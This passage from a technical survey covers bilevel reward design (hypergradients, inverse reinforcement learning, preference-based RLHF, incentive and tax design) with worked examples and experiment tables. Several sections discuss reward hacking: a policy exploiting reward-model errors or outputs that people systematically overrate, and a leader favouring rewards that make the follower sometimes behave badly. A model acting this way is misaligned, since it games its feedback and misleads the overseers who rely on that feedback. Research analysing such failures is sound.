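With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, this limit is ten times as high. How much the response grows with it depends on whether the follower can revise its choice. In the two-state example, a follower who stays in A can still go to B at the next step, so at x = ln 2 the same change in γ raises the response only from 0.41 to 0.49. If the follower instead chooses once between B and a state that gives no reward forever, the response at even odds and λ = 1 is 2.25 with γ = 0.9 and 24.75 with γ = 0.99. A long horizon therefore causes the most trouble when early choices are irreversible.

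A large response also limits the leader's step size. Near a maximum, gradient ascent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of F. At the best bonus, this limit is 1.45 for a temperature of 0.5 and 0.02 for a temperature of 0.01. A leader who lowers the temperature during learning must therefore take smaller steps, which is partly why convergence with cooling is so slow.

### Local optima and ways around them

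Followers with different preferences can give the leader's payoff several peaks. Suppose half the followers have an effort cost of 1 and half have an effort cost of 1.8, and the leader must offer everyone the same bonus. Each follower's work is worth 3 to the leader, and the temperature is 0.1. A leader who starts with a bonus of 1 follows the gradient to 1.29, where almost everyone who works is from the first group and the average payoff is 0.82. A bonus of 1.93 would attract most of the second group too and raise the average payoff to 0.96. Between these peaks, the payoff falls to a minimum of 0.78 at a bonus of 1.55. The hypergradient is zero at all three bonuses, so convergence to any of them would satisfy the theorems.

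Random errors in the gradient can move the leader past such a valley. Thoma and colleagues report that HPGD's noisy steps escaped a local optimum in a grid world where a method with exact gradients stayed stuck. In general, though, noise is weak protection against getting stuck. In the example, it would have to push the bonus up by 0.26 against the slope, and noise that strong could also push the leader off the better peak.

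Starting at a high temperature and then lowering it is more systematic. At a temperature of 0.5, the payoff in this example has a single peak, at a bonus of 1.60. As the temperature falls to 0.1, that peak moves to a bonus of 1.93, so a leader who follows the peak ends at the better bonus.

Like the other theorems, Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem for a falling temperature guarantees only a stationary point, not this outcome, although the point is stationary for the unregularised problem. The guarantee also requires a lot of computation, but the rates in the table are upper bounds, so the actual amount may be much lower.

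### Followers that do not fit the model

The softmax formula can mislead the leader even when it predicts the follower's current behaviour perfectly. Many learning agents take the action they consider best most of the time and explore at random otherwise. Suppose such a follower picks the better of working and resting 90% of the time and chooses between them at random the other 10%. If the cost of effort is 1, the follower works 95% of the time at any bonus above 1, so raising the bonus further gains the leader nothing.

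A leader who assumes a softmax follower with a temperature of 0.05 would compute a response of 0.95 · 0.05/0.05 = 0.95. At a bonus of 1.5, its estimated hypergradient is +0.48, while the true one is −0.95. The leader therefore raises the bonus until it reaches 2 and earns 0.95, when a bonus of 1.01 would have earned 1.89. The leader can detect the mistake by raising the bonus from 1.5 to 1.6. Under the softmax assumption, this should increase the log-odds of working by 2, but this follower's behaviour would stay the same.

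For a true softmax follower, a wrong temperature scales the response term and moves the point where the leader stops. Suppose the true temperature is 0.5, so the best bonus is 1.40 and earns 1.10. The leader observes the follower's actual behaviour at every step but uses the wrong temperature in the formula:

| Assumed temperature | Final bonus | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.40 | 1.10 |
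| 0.25 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.69 | 0.30 |

An error of a factor of two in either direction reduces the payoff by less than a tenth, but a severe underestimate is much worse. The leader then believes that a small increase in the bonus will eliminate the remaining resting, so it keeps raising the bonus. It ends up with less than the 1.02 earned by the earlier leader that made the same mistake but planned entirely from its model. Observing the follower's behaviour therefore does not correct a wrong belief about how that behaviour responds to the reward.

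A restricted policy network causes an error that more data cannot remove. In Saxena and colleagues' bound for AHO, the terms for the network's mismatch with the softmax stay the same as the leader collects more samples. A richer network reduces the mismatch, but the leader can choose one only if it controls the follower's design.

### Several optimal policies

If the follower has several optimal policies, the leader's objective depends on which one the follower adopts. Chakraborty and colleagues assume this case does not arise, and Zeng and colleagues select the optimal policy with the highest entropy.

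Saxena and colleagues instead select one optimum locally. They assume that at least one optimal θ has an invertible Hessian at each reward the leader visits. The leader differentiates along the smooth branch of solutions through that θ. They argue that this assumption is weaker than requiring a unique optimum, because it allows other optima elsewhere. The branch describes the actual follower only if the follower stays on it, for example because each round of training starts from the previous policy.

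However, their other assumptions remove most of this freedom. An invertible Hessian makes the selected optimum an isolated peak. If J had a second peak of the same height, there would be a pass between the two where J is below its maximum and the gradient is zero. The PL condition rules out such a point, so if it holds over the whole parameter space, an isolated optimum must be the only one. The selection argument adds something only if the condition holds in a smaller region, and the proof must then show that training stays in that region.

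### Hardness without smoothing

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best reward in every instance of the unregularised problem. Zhang and Parkes showed this for incentives with a limit on their expected total. Later, in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2024) study a leader who adds bonuses from a limited budget to the follower's own reward, after which the follower picks the policy with the highest combined reward. They prove that finding the leader's best bonuses is NP-hard, and give polynomial-time approximation algorithms for two special cases: MDPs whose states form a tree, and deterministic MDPs with a finite horizon.

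Smoothing does not remove this difficulty. If the temperature is low enough that the best reward for the smoothed problem can be used to find the best reward for the original, solving the smoothed problem is at least as hard as solving the original. Gradient methods are consistent with this result because they guarantee only a stationary point, which can be far worse than the best reward. In problems with the special structure that Ben-Porat and colleagues identify, a leader could instead use their algorithms, which provide a guarantee on the payoff.

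Even finding an approximately stationary point, where the hypergradient is small, can be intractable. Chen, Xu and Zhang prove this for general bilevel problems in which the follower minimises a convex function that may have flat directions. Their result covers "zero-respecting" algorithms, such as gradient descent from zero, which change a variable only after some gradient they have computed was nonzero in it. When the follower's function satisfies the PL condition, they give a first-order method that finds such a point at the 1/ε³ rate mentioned above.

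An unregularised follower's problem, written in terms of how often the follower takes each action in each state, is a linear program. It is convex but has no curvature, and ties create flat directions, the same weakness as the hard cases in the hardness proof. That proof covers general functions, so it does not show that any particular MDP is intractable. But it does mean that a convergence proof for a gradient method has to use something beyond convexity, such as an entropy bonus or the special structure of the MDP.

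## Learning rewards from demonstrations and preferences

So far the leader has had a known objective and searched for a reward that achieves it. A leader may instead need to infer what someone else wants, either from an expert's demonstrations or from preferences, where a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. In both cases the leader adjusts x until the reward function and the follower's optimal policy under it fit the evidence, so the hypergradient applies here too.

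### Inverse reinforcement learning as a bilevel problem

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly optimally for a reward function that the leader cannot see. The leader searches for an x whose best response π*(x) matches the expert's policy π_E. Most measures of this match depend on x only through π*(x), so the direct term is zero. A leader who ignored the response term would therefore never change x.

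A reward fitted to the states the expert visits can still guide the learner in states the expert avoids. Copying the expert's actions would be simpler, but the demonstrations contain little or no data from those states.

Neu and Szepesvári minimised the squared difference between the two policies:

Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a ( π_x(a | s) − π_E(a | s) )²

Here μ(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s, and π_x is a softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-values for r_x. The derivative of π_x comes from the softmax derivative and a recursion for the Q-values, as in the closed form.

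Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the expert is exactly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is then optimal. The softmax rules out this trivial answer, since a follower without rewards acts uniformly at random. But some changes in x may still barely affect the policy, and plain gradient descent makes slow progress along them. Neu and Szepesvári therefore used natural gradients. They multiply the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of DᵀD, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to x. This measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy, so the units of the reward features don't matter for small steps.

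They tested this on 10 × 10 grids where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The true reward was a random combination of five features, and the learner saw ten expert trajectories of 100 steps. The comparison method, the max-margin algorithm of Abbeel and Ng (2004), looks for a policy that collects the same discounted total of each feature as the expert. RPROP is a rule that adapts the step size for each parameter. The table gives the average squared error of the learned policy:

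| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly mixed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With random errors added | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Plain gradients did best with the true features, but not when the features were mixed or wrong. Max margin did worst in every row, even though Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy it found in 100 iterations. They attribute its poor results to the scaling of the features, because a policy can match every feature total closely and still perform badly if the expert cares a lot about a feature that the learner measures on a small scale. The natural-gradient method also beat max margin on a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a 4 × 4 lake under changing winds.

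The main obstacle was the amount of computation, because the method has to solve an MDP after every change in x. Neu and Szepesvári suggested running the reward updates and the planning side by side, since a small change in x should only slightly change the solution.

### A likelihood that telescopes

With a softmax expert and a different measure of fit, the gradient becomes much simpler. Suppose the leader maximises the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

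L(x) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π*(a_t | s_t) ]

The closed form gives log π*(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ, and Q(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaged over the expert's trajectories, this becomes:

λL(x) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_x(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ) ]

The sum telescopes. The first step contributes +γV(s₁) and the second contributes −γV(s₁), and the same cancellation happens at every later step. Only the value of the starting state survives:

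λL(x) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t r_x(s_t, a_t) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

By the envelope theorem, ∇V(s₀) is the expected discounted sum of ∇r along the learner's own path. The gradient is therefore:

∇L(x) = (1/λ) ( E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_x(s_t, a_t) ] − E_learner[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_x(s_t, a_t) ] )

The leader raises rewards where the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers them where the learner goes more often. Computing this update requires only two sets of trajectories, without a Hessian, a derivative of the policy or centring of Q-values.

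In the two-state example, where the follower can stay in A or go to B, suppose the expert goes to B 80% of the time. Starting from A, it spends 8.78 discounted steps in B. At x = ln 2, the learner goes to B half the time and spends 8.18 discounted steps there. With λ = 1, the gradient is the difference between the two, 0.60. Differentiating the action probabilities directly gives the same result but takes more work. The gradient reaches zero at x = 1.76, where the learner also goes to B 80% of the time. If the expert always went to B, the likelihood would keep rising with x and no finite reward would maximize it, so the leader would have to limit the size of the reward.

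If the reward is a weighted sum of features, V is convex in the weights and L is concave, so a point with zero gradient is a global maximum of L. At that maximum, the learner's discounted feature totals equal the expert's. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random policy that satisfies this equality. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proved that this constrained problem and maximizing L are duals of each other and have the same optimal value.

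### One policy update per reward update

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues also implemented the side-by-side scheme that Neu and Szepesvári proposed. Each iteration evaluates the current policy's soft Q-function, takes its softmax as the new policy, and samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy. It then moves x along the difference between the two trajectories' discounted sums of ∇r. They fix the temperature λ at 1, which loses no generality if x can scale the reward freely, because the expert's behaviour depends only on r/λ.

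The learner's policy is never fully trained for the current reward, but it tracks the optimal policy as the reward changes. Each policy update shrinks the error in the Q-values by a factor of γ, and each reward update adds an error proportional to the change in the reward parameters x. With a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient over K iterations falls in proportion to 1/√K, even for nonlinear rewards. Reaching an average squared gradient of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² policy updates and the same number of reward updates.

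The experiments used simulated robots and a single expert trajectory, with scores averaged over six random seeds. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, and f-IRL, an earlier method, learns a reward for each state by matching the states the expert visits.

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | f-IRL | Reward on states | Reward on states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
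| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The gap between behaviour cloning and the other methods shows how much a reward helps when demonstrations are scarce. The better of the two new versions beats f-IRL by only 1% to 9%. Which version is better depends on the robot, and each does worse than f-IRL on at least one robot.

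The algorithm has to run the learner in the environment, which Zeng, Garcia and colleagues list as a limitation. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the likelihood objective but finds the learner's Q-function by conservative Q-learning, which works from stored data and keeps value estimates low for actions the data do not support.

### When the short formula fails

The cancellation depends on the discount weights γ^t. If the leader weights every recorded step equally, as an ordinary likelihood does, a multiple of V remains at each state the expert visits, and the leader has to estimate ∇V at all of them. The squared loss of Neu and Szepesvári does not telescope either and needs the full softmax derivative. Neither case requires a Hessian as long as the follower is a true softmax.

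The short formula also requires the expert and the learner to have the same transition probabilities. Suppose the expert in the two-state example still tries to go to B 80% of the time, but only half its attempts succeed. It then spends 7.83 discounted steps in B. At x = 1.76, a learner whose attempts always succeed matches the expert's choices exactly but spends 8.78 discounted steps in B. The likelihood is at its maximum there, yet the short formula gives −0.95. Following it lowers x until the learner goes to B only 40% of the time, which reproduces the expert's failures.

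This may be acceptable if the leader wants the learner to visit the same states. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues tested it with an ant-like robot as the expert and a version with disabled legs as the learner, using a reward that depended only on the state. The learner scored 222, compared with 189 for f-IRL and 320 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Reusing a fitted reward under new dynamics brings back the ambiguity that Kusaka and colleagues faced, because the reward may be a shaped version of the true one. Making the reward depend only on the state helps, because a shaping term generally varies with the action. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues fitted a reward on the intact ant and retrained the disabled ant on it. The disabled ant scored 188, which is only 59% of what the true reward achieved but higher than the earlier methods f-IRL (156) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (130).

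### Preferences between trajectories

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Comparing two attempts is often easier, and the usual way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R_x(τ) be the sum of the rewards r_x along trajectory τ. The model gives the probability that a person prefers τ₀ to τ₁ as:

P_x(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) = exp R_x(τ₀) / ( exp R_x(τ₀) + exp R_x(τ₁) )

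Only the difference in total reward matters. A difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually alternates between three steps. The designer trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons of its trajectories, and refits the reward to make the observed choices likely. The refitting step ignores the follower's response, which Chakraborty and colleagues include. In *PARL*, the leader maximises:

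F(x) = E[ log P_x(the person's choice) ], where both trajectories come from π*(x)

Let ℓ be the logarithm inside the expectation. Differentiating gives two terms:

dF/dx = E[ ∇ℓ ] + E[ ℓ · Σ ∇ log π*(a | s) ]

The sum runs over every step of both trajectories. The first expectation is the direct term, which improves the predictions on the current pairs. The standard procedure uses only this term. The second is the response term, which changes the kinds of pairs the follower produces. Shen and colleagues also learned rewards from comparisons, using their penalty method, and Saxena and colleagues designed AHO to estimate this objective's response term without a Hessian.

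Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on a walking robot from the DeepMind Control Suite and on two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers supplied the preferences by comparing trajectories using the true reward, with human-like flaws such as random mistakes and more weight on recent steps. The baselines were PEBBLE, which explores before any feedback arrives and relabels old experience whenever the reward changes, and PEBBLE with SURF, which adds automatically labelled pairs and altered copies of the data.

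Averaged over five seeds, A-PARL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. After half a million steps, A-PARL could open the door, while the arm trained with PEBBLE got stuck. The comparison with SURF is less informative because Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately limited the extra data SURF could use and say that more would improve its performance.

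These runs used first-order approximations, so they almost certainly did not compute the full Hessian. The appendix does not specify the approximation used for each task. The baselines had the same hyperparameters, so PEBBLE is roughly the method without the response term. The results therefore suggest that some estimate of that term helped, but they don't show how accurate the estimate has to be.

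### Easy comparisons and good behaviour

The objective itself may be flawed, because the leader is scored on how well it predicts the person's choices and can raise its score by making those choices easier to predict. When two trajectories are both excellent, they are hard to tell apart, so the best possible prediction gives each a probability of about one half, for a log-likelihood of about −0.69. When one is excellent and the other terrible, the choice is nearly certain and the log-likelihood is close to zero. The response term therefore favours rewards under which the follower sometimes behaves badly.

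Suppose a follower picks between a good and a bad answer whose true rewards differ by 3. The leader learns a difference of x, and the follower picks the good answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A person then compares two of the follower's answers, drawn independently, and chooses at random if they are the same.

| | Standard procedure | With the response term |
|---|---|---|
| Learned difference in reward | 3.00 | 1.16 |
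| Chance of the good answer | 95% | 76% |
| Average log-likelihood | −0.65 | −0.56 |

The standard procedure recovers the true reward because the direct term is zero only where the model predicts mixed pairs correctly. The full hypergradient leads to a better score on the stated objective but a worse follower. The same holds whenever the reward function can represent the true preferences exactly, because the true reward then makes the direct term zero for any distribution of trajectories, and the response term can only move the leader away from the true reward.

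*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which applies the bilevel objective to language models, treats this pull as a benefit. It argues that the response term makes the two answers as diverse as possible and so ensures efficient exploration. Varied pairs do teach the leader more than near-identical ones, but this justifies the term only while the leader is collecting data. In the example, the final follower still gives the bad answer a quarter of the time. A leader could use the response term to gather comparisons and then fit the final reward without it.

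A better argument for the response term applies when no x fits all the preferences. The leader then has to choose where its reward should be accurate, and the response term steers the follower away from behaviour that the reward misjudges. This effect is strongest where the reward is confidently wrong, because the loss is 4.6 when the reward gives a 1% chance to the choice that the person makes, compared with 0.69 when it gives a 50% chance.

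The distortion also depends on how reliably the judge notices small differences. If the judge notices them reliably, the choice between even two good trajectories is predictable, and the leader gains little from bad ones. Chakraborty and colleagues measured success by the true reward, not by the likelihood, so any distortion in their tasks must have been smaller than the benefit. With noisy human judges and nearly equal answers, the distortion could be larger than the benefit.

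### Language models as followers

A language model writes one token at a time, but in RLHF the reward usually arrives once, for the whole response. The prompt s can therefore serve as the state and the complete response y as a single action. Fine-tuning maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, so the best response is:

π*(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) exp( r_x(s, y)/λ ) / Z(s)

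Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Since no later states exist, the Q-function is the reward itself, and the derivative is:

∇ log π*(y | s) = (1/λ) ( ∇r_x(s, y) − E_{y′ from π*}[ ∇r_x(s, y′) ] )

The leader estimates it by sampling several responses to the same prompt and subtracting the average of their reward gradients. This requires differentiating the reward model but not the language model. SoBiRL's truncation to the immediate reward is exact in this setting.

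How strongly the fine-tuned policy responds to a change in reward depends heavily on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and λ = 0.1. When that answer has no reward advantage over the alternatives, its probability rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of reward. When its advantage is 0.46, the policy gives it half the time and the rate is 2.5. A leader can therefore see almost no effect from rewarding rare answers until the reward is large enough to make them common. The formula also assumes that fine-tuning reaches the optimum, which a short training run will not do exactly.

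Ding and colleagues took a different route, because they considered hypergradients infeasible for models with billions of parameters and thought that the approximations in *PARL* "can be arbitrarily bad". Chakraborty is a lead author of both papers. They solve the softmax formula for the reward:

r_x(s, y) = λ log( π*(y | s) / π_ref(y | s) ) + λ log Z(s)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(s) cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, relies on this substitution to train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. In *SAIL*, the substitution reduces the bilevel problem to a single level. The comparisons come from the model itself, so the gradient has the usual DPO term plus the response term, which is now an ordinary policy gradient. A leader who wants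 to keep a separate reward model can still avoid the Hessian by using the one-step derivative above.

Ding and colleagues trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on a mix of the original comparisons and new ones labeled by either the model being trained or a separate reward model. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's response beat the preferred response in the dataset, and to score the model's answers on MT-Bench, a general benchmark, out of ten.

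| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| Dataset responses, own labels | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| Own responses, own labels | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| Own responses, reward model's labels | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

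Models trained on their own responses had clearly higher win rates than models trained with DPO, although their MT-Bench scores changed little. But DPO used only the fixed dataset, so the gains reflect both the fresh responses and the added gradient. The weights found in a search on a smaller model are more informative. The response term worked best with a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, whereas the exact hypergradient would give it a weight of 1. When the model generated its own responses and labels, training became unstable above 0.4. Either noise or the pull towards easy comparisons could explain this.

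Another possible problem is that the *SAIL* objective may not be concave. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models in which only the last layer changes, and could prove concavity only very close to the starting model. Their proof requires the model's predicted preference between any two responses to stay between 41% and 59%, so the guarantee ends before the model has learned any clear preference. To fix this, they add a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model to the current one. The curvature of this penalty is the Fisher information matrix, which is positive, so a large enough weight makes the whole objective concave within a fixed distance of the start. But a heavy penalty also keeps the model close to the reference. Wu and colleagues report better results than plain *SAIL* on simulated robots and language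 models.

Neither version protects against wrong labels, so *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the *SAIL* loss with its worst value over all labelling rules within a fixed distance of the assumed one.

### Handing over a different reward

A leader who knows a user's preferences exactly may still do better by training the model on a reward that differs from them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) studies this case, with the reward model's provider as leader and the language model as follower. The KL penalty keeps the follower close to its reference model, so the follower responds only partly to the reward, and the leader can compensate by exaggerating the user's preferences in the reward.

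By the one-step derivative, raising the reward of one response slightly changes the user's expected utility in proportion to that response's utility minus the current average. The leader should therefore raise the reward of every above-average response and lower the rest until they reach the allowed limits. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equally often, their utilities are 0, 1 and 2, λ is 1, and rewards must lie between 0 and 2. Using the true utilities as rewards gives an average utility of 1.58, while rewards of 0, 0 and 2 give 1.68.

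The bound on the rewards matters because exaggerating them also magnifies any error in the leader's estimate of the user's preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats the bound as a setting that controls how far the follower can move from the reference model, and therefore how much it can exploit these errors.

### When the policy is the leader

In practice, RLHF often retrains the reward model on fresh outputs while the language model keeps training, so either one can be the leader. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses the order used in *PARL*, making the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. The reward model is trained on human judgements of the policy's outputs. Implicit differentiation applies as before, with the Hessian and cross-derivative of the reward model's training loss.

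They call the response term the parameter-steering term and show that it acts like an addition to the reward. Each output earns its current reward plus the effect that training the reward model on it would have on the rewards of the policy's outputs in general. If the reward model overrates an output, producing that output usually leads to training that corrects the mistake, so a policy that accounts for this has less incentive to exploit the mistake.

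Suppose, as an extreme case, that the reward model is a single number, the average true quality of recent outputs. Every output then earns the same reward, so optimizing the policy with that reward held fixed does not improve it. If the optimization also accounts for how better outputs will raise the number when the reward model is retrained, the effective reward for each output varies exactly with that output's true quality.

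Standard training omits the term. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the omission steers the policy toward outputs where the reward model is unreliable, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce the errors. They call this failure alignment collapse. In their small experiments, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility. Their correction replaces the inverse Hessian with products of gradients, much like the identity approximation. It prevented the collapse in simulations and in a training pipeline for Llama-3.2-1B.

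*PARL* suits a designer who will fix a reward and then fully train a policy on it. The reversed order suits a deployed system whose reward model is retrained on the policy's new outputs between policy updates. It also depends more on the judges' accuracy, because a policy that anticipates how its outputs will change the reward model can gain from outputs that people systematically overrate.

Other recent work uses the Stackelberg order without reward parameters. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leader and follower are both policies, and the follower receives the leader's response before generating its own. A single language model can fill both roles with different prompts, which saves memory. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model against each other, with a payoff that measures how much five preference models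 disagree about their responses. The follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's, which helps it keep up with the leader.

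## Designing incentives, taxes and penalties

A reward function learned from demonstrations or preferences exists only in software, so the leader can choose almost any values for it. Payments to people are more restricted. Adding the same amount to every reward usually leaves a follower's choices unchanged, but if the rewards are payments, the leader has to pay that amount at every step. Most employers cannot offer negative pay, and fines have limits. The same pay scheme or tax schedule also has to work for people with different preferences.

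### Writing payments into the objective

Economists call the leader a principal and the follower an agent. In the version that Thoma and colleagues give, the principal adds a non-negative bonus b_x to the agent's own reward r_ξ, where ξ is the agent's type:

principal: maximise over x the average over ξ of E[ Σ_t γ^t r_L(s_t, a_t) ]

agent of type ξ: maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_ξ(s_t, a_t) + b_x(s_t, a_t) ) ]

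The principal's reward r_L does not include the bonus, so this version needs a budget, as in the problem that Ben-Porat and colleagues proved NP-hard. A contract includes the cost directly. The principal cannot see the agent's action, only the state that follows, so it pays x(s, s′) for a move from s to s′. The agent bears a cost c_ξ(s, a) for its action:

principal: maximise over x the average over ξ of E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_L(s_t, s_{t+1}) − x(s_t, s_{t+1}) ) ]

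agent of type ξ: maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t ( x(s_t, s_{t+1}) − c_ξ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

The direct term for each payment is now the negative of the discounted number of times the principal expects to make that payment. The principal can estimate this number by counting.

Paying for results costs more than paying for actions. Suppose a careful service takes a technician 1 unit of effort and keeps the machine running the next day with probability 0.9, while a quick one takes no effort and works with probability 0.1. A running machine is worth 3.75 to the employer, and the temperature λ is 0.5. An employer who can see which service was done does best by paying 1.40 for a careful one, and earns 1.48 on average. An employer who sees only whether the machine runs does best by paying about 1.6 when it does, and earns 1.31 on average, partly because the employer sometimes pays for a quick service that happened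 to work. If a quick service worked half the time and a running machine were worth 7.5, the employer would do best to pay nothing for results, but could still profit by paying a bonus for careful work if it were visible.

It also matters whether the leader pays for what it offers or for what the follower collects. In the problem that Ma and colleagues study, the leader subtracts a cost h(x) from its return, for example a constant times the sum of all the payments on offer. They show with a small example that the resulting objective need not be concave. The follower earns 1 from one option and nothing from another, which is worth 1 to the leader. The leader can add x to the second option, at a cost of x whether or not the follower takes it. With a temperature of 0.1, the leader's payoff is:

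1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1)/0.1)) − x

The best payment is zero. But a leader that starts at x = 1 climbs to a second peak at x = 1.21, where it loses 0.32. If the leader paid only when the follower took the option, the best payment would be 0.87, for a profit of 0.03.

### Adjusting payments from observed behaviour

Ma and colleagues assume that the leader knows the transition probabilities and the temperature but not the follower's reward. Their gradient multiplies the effect of the follower's Q-values on the leader's return by the effect of the payments on those Q-values. The leader estimates the two effects from separate sets of trajectories, because the product of two estimates from the same data would generally be biased. After each gradient step, the leader sets any negative payment to zero.

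The resulting estimate has a small bias, although they call it unbiased. The first factor requires the follower's action probabilities, which the leader estimates from the same trajectories as its own returns. With a single decision and 20 trajectories, this reuse makes the estimated effect 5% too small on average.

In their first test, the leader could pay for one action in one state of a small MDP. For cost weights of up to 0.3, the best payment they found stayed at about 1.33 and raised the leader's return before costs from 0.15 to 0.65. The payment dropped to 0.11 at a weight of 0.4 and to zero at 0.5. The follower's policy changes smoothly with the payment, but the best payment can jump when the leader's payoff has two peaks. When the leader had to estimate the gradient, 200 trajectories per step gave nearly the same results as exact gradients, but with only 20, the payoff oscillated.

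A second test, on a 6 × 6 grid, showed that the leader's payoff also depends on where it can offer payments. At a cost weight of 0.8, paying for one move in one cell left the leader with a payoff of 0.81. When the leader could instead pay for any move in two other cells, it paid nothing and earned almost nothing. The leader must choose these cells before it starts, and Ma and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

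### Penalties on a grid with two goals

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD, which estimates the hypergradient from the follower's rollouts, on a grid divided into four rooms. The follower has one of two goals, each half the time, and earns 1 for reaching it. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 2/3 and at random otherwise. The leader earns 1 when the follower passes through a target cell, and it can spread a total penalty of 0.2 over the cells to steer the follower there. Kudo and colleagues later simplified this task, keeping the leader's reward and total penalty but not the follower's two possible goals.

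When the follower reaches its goal, the leader loses reward equal to a cost weight times the total size of all penalties on the grid, including those the follower avoided. The printed formula would add this amount to the leader's reward, because the penalties are negative numbers, but the text and the results treat it as a deduction.

HPGD's competitors were Adaptive Model Design, which computes exact gradients, and a zeroth-order search. The table gives the leader's average score over ten random seeds:

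| Temperature | Cost weight | HPGD | Adaptive Model Design | Zeroth-order search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

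HPGD far outperformed Adaptive Model Design in two settings, matched it in two and did worse in the other five. Thoma and colleagues say they chose the first setting to show how HPGD can escape a local optimum.

That optimum exists because the two goals need different amounts of intervention. The shortest path to the second goal already runs through the target's room, so small penalties are enough to shift it onto the target cell. The shortest path to the first goal runs through another room, and the leader has to block it completely. At a temperature of 0.001, partly blocking the corridor costs the leader money but has almost no effect, so the gradient points towards removing the penalties there. Adaptive Model Design and the zeroth-order search used 38% and 26% of the budget and steered only the followers heading for the second goal. HPGD also stayed in the local optimum until about step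 5,000, then went on to spend the whole budget.

HPGD may not escape reliably. Its standard error in this setting was 0.088, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.28, and some probably stayed stuck. At the same temperature, HPGD with only recorded trajectories got stuck in Kudo and colleagues' one-goal version. The simplest method, zeroth-order search, was also the fastest on a grid this small. All the runs in the table took 2 hours with it, 17 with HPGD and 40 with Adaptive Model Design.

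### Taxing two kinds of household

In the second experiment, the leader is a government that sets an income tax and a separate value-added tax (VAT) on each of three goods. At every step, a household chooses how many hours to work and how much of each good to buy, and it saves whatever it does not spend. It values savings and consumption and dislikes long hours. Half the households have preference weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three goods, and the other half have weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. VAT enters the household's reward, while the income tax affects the transitions by changing how savings grow.

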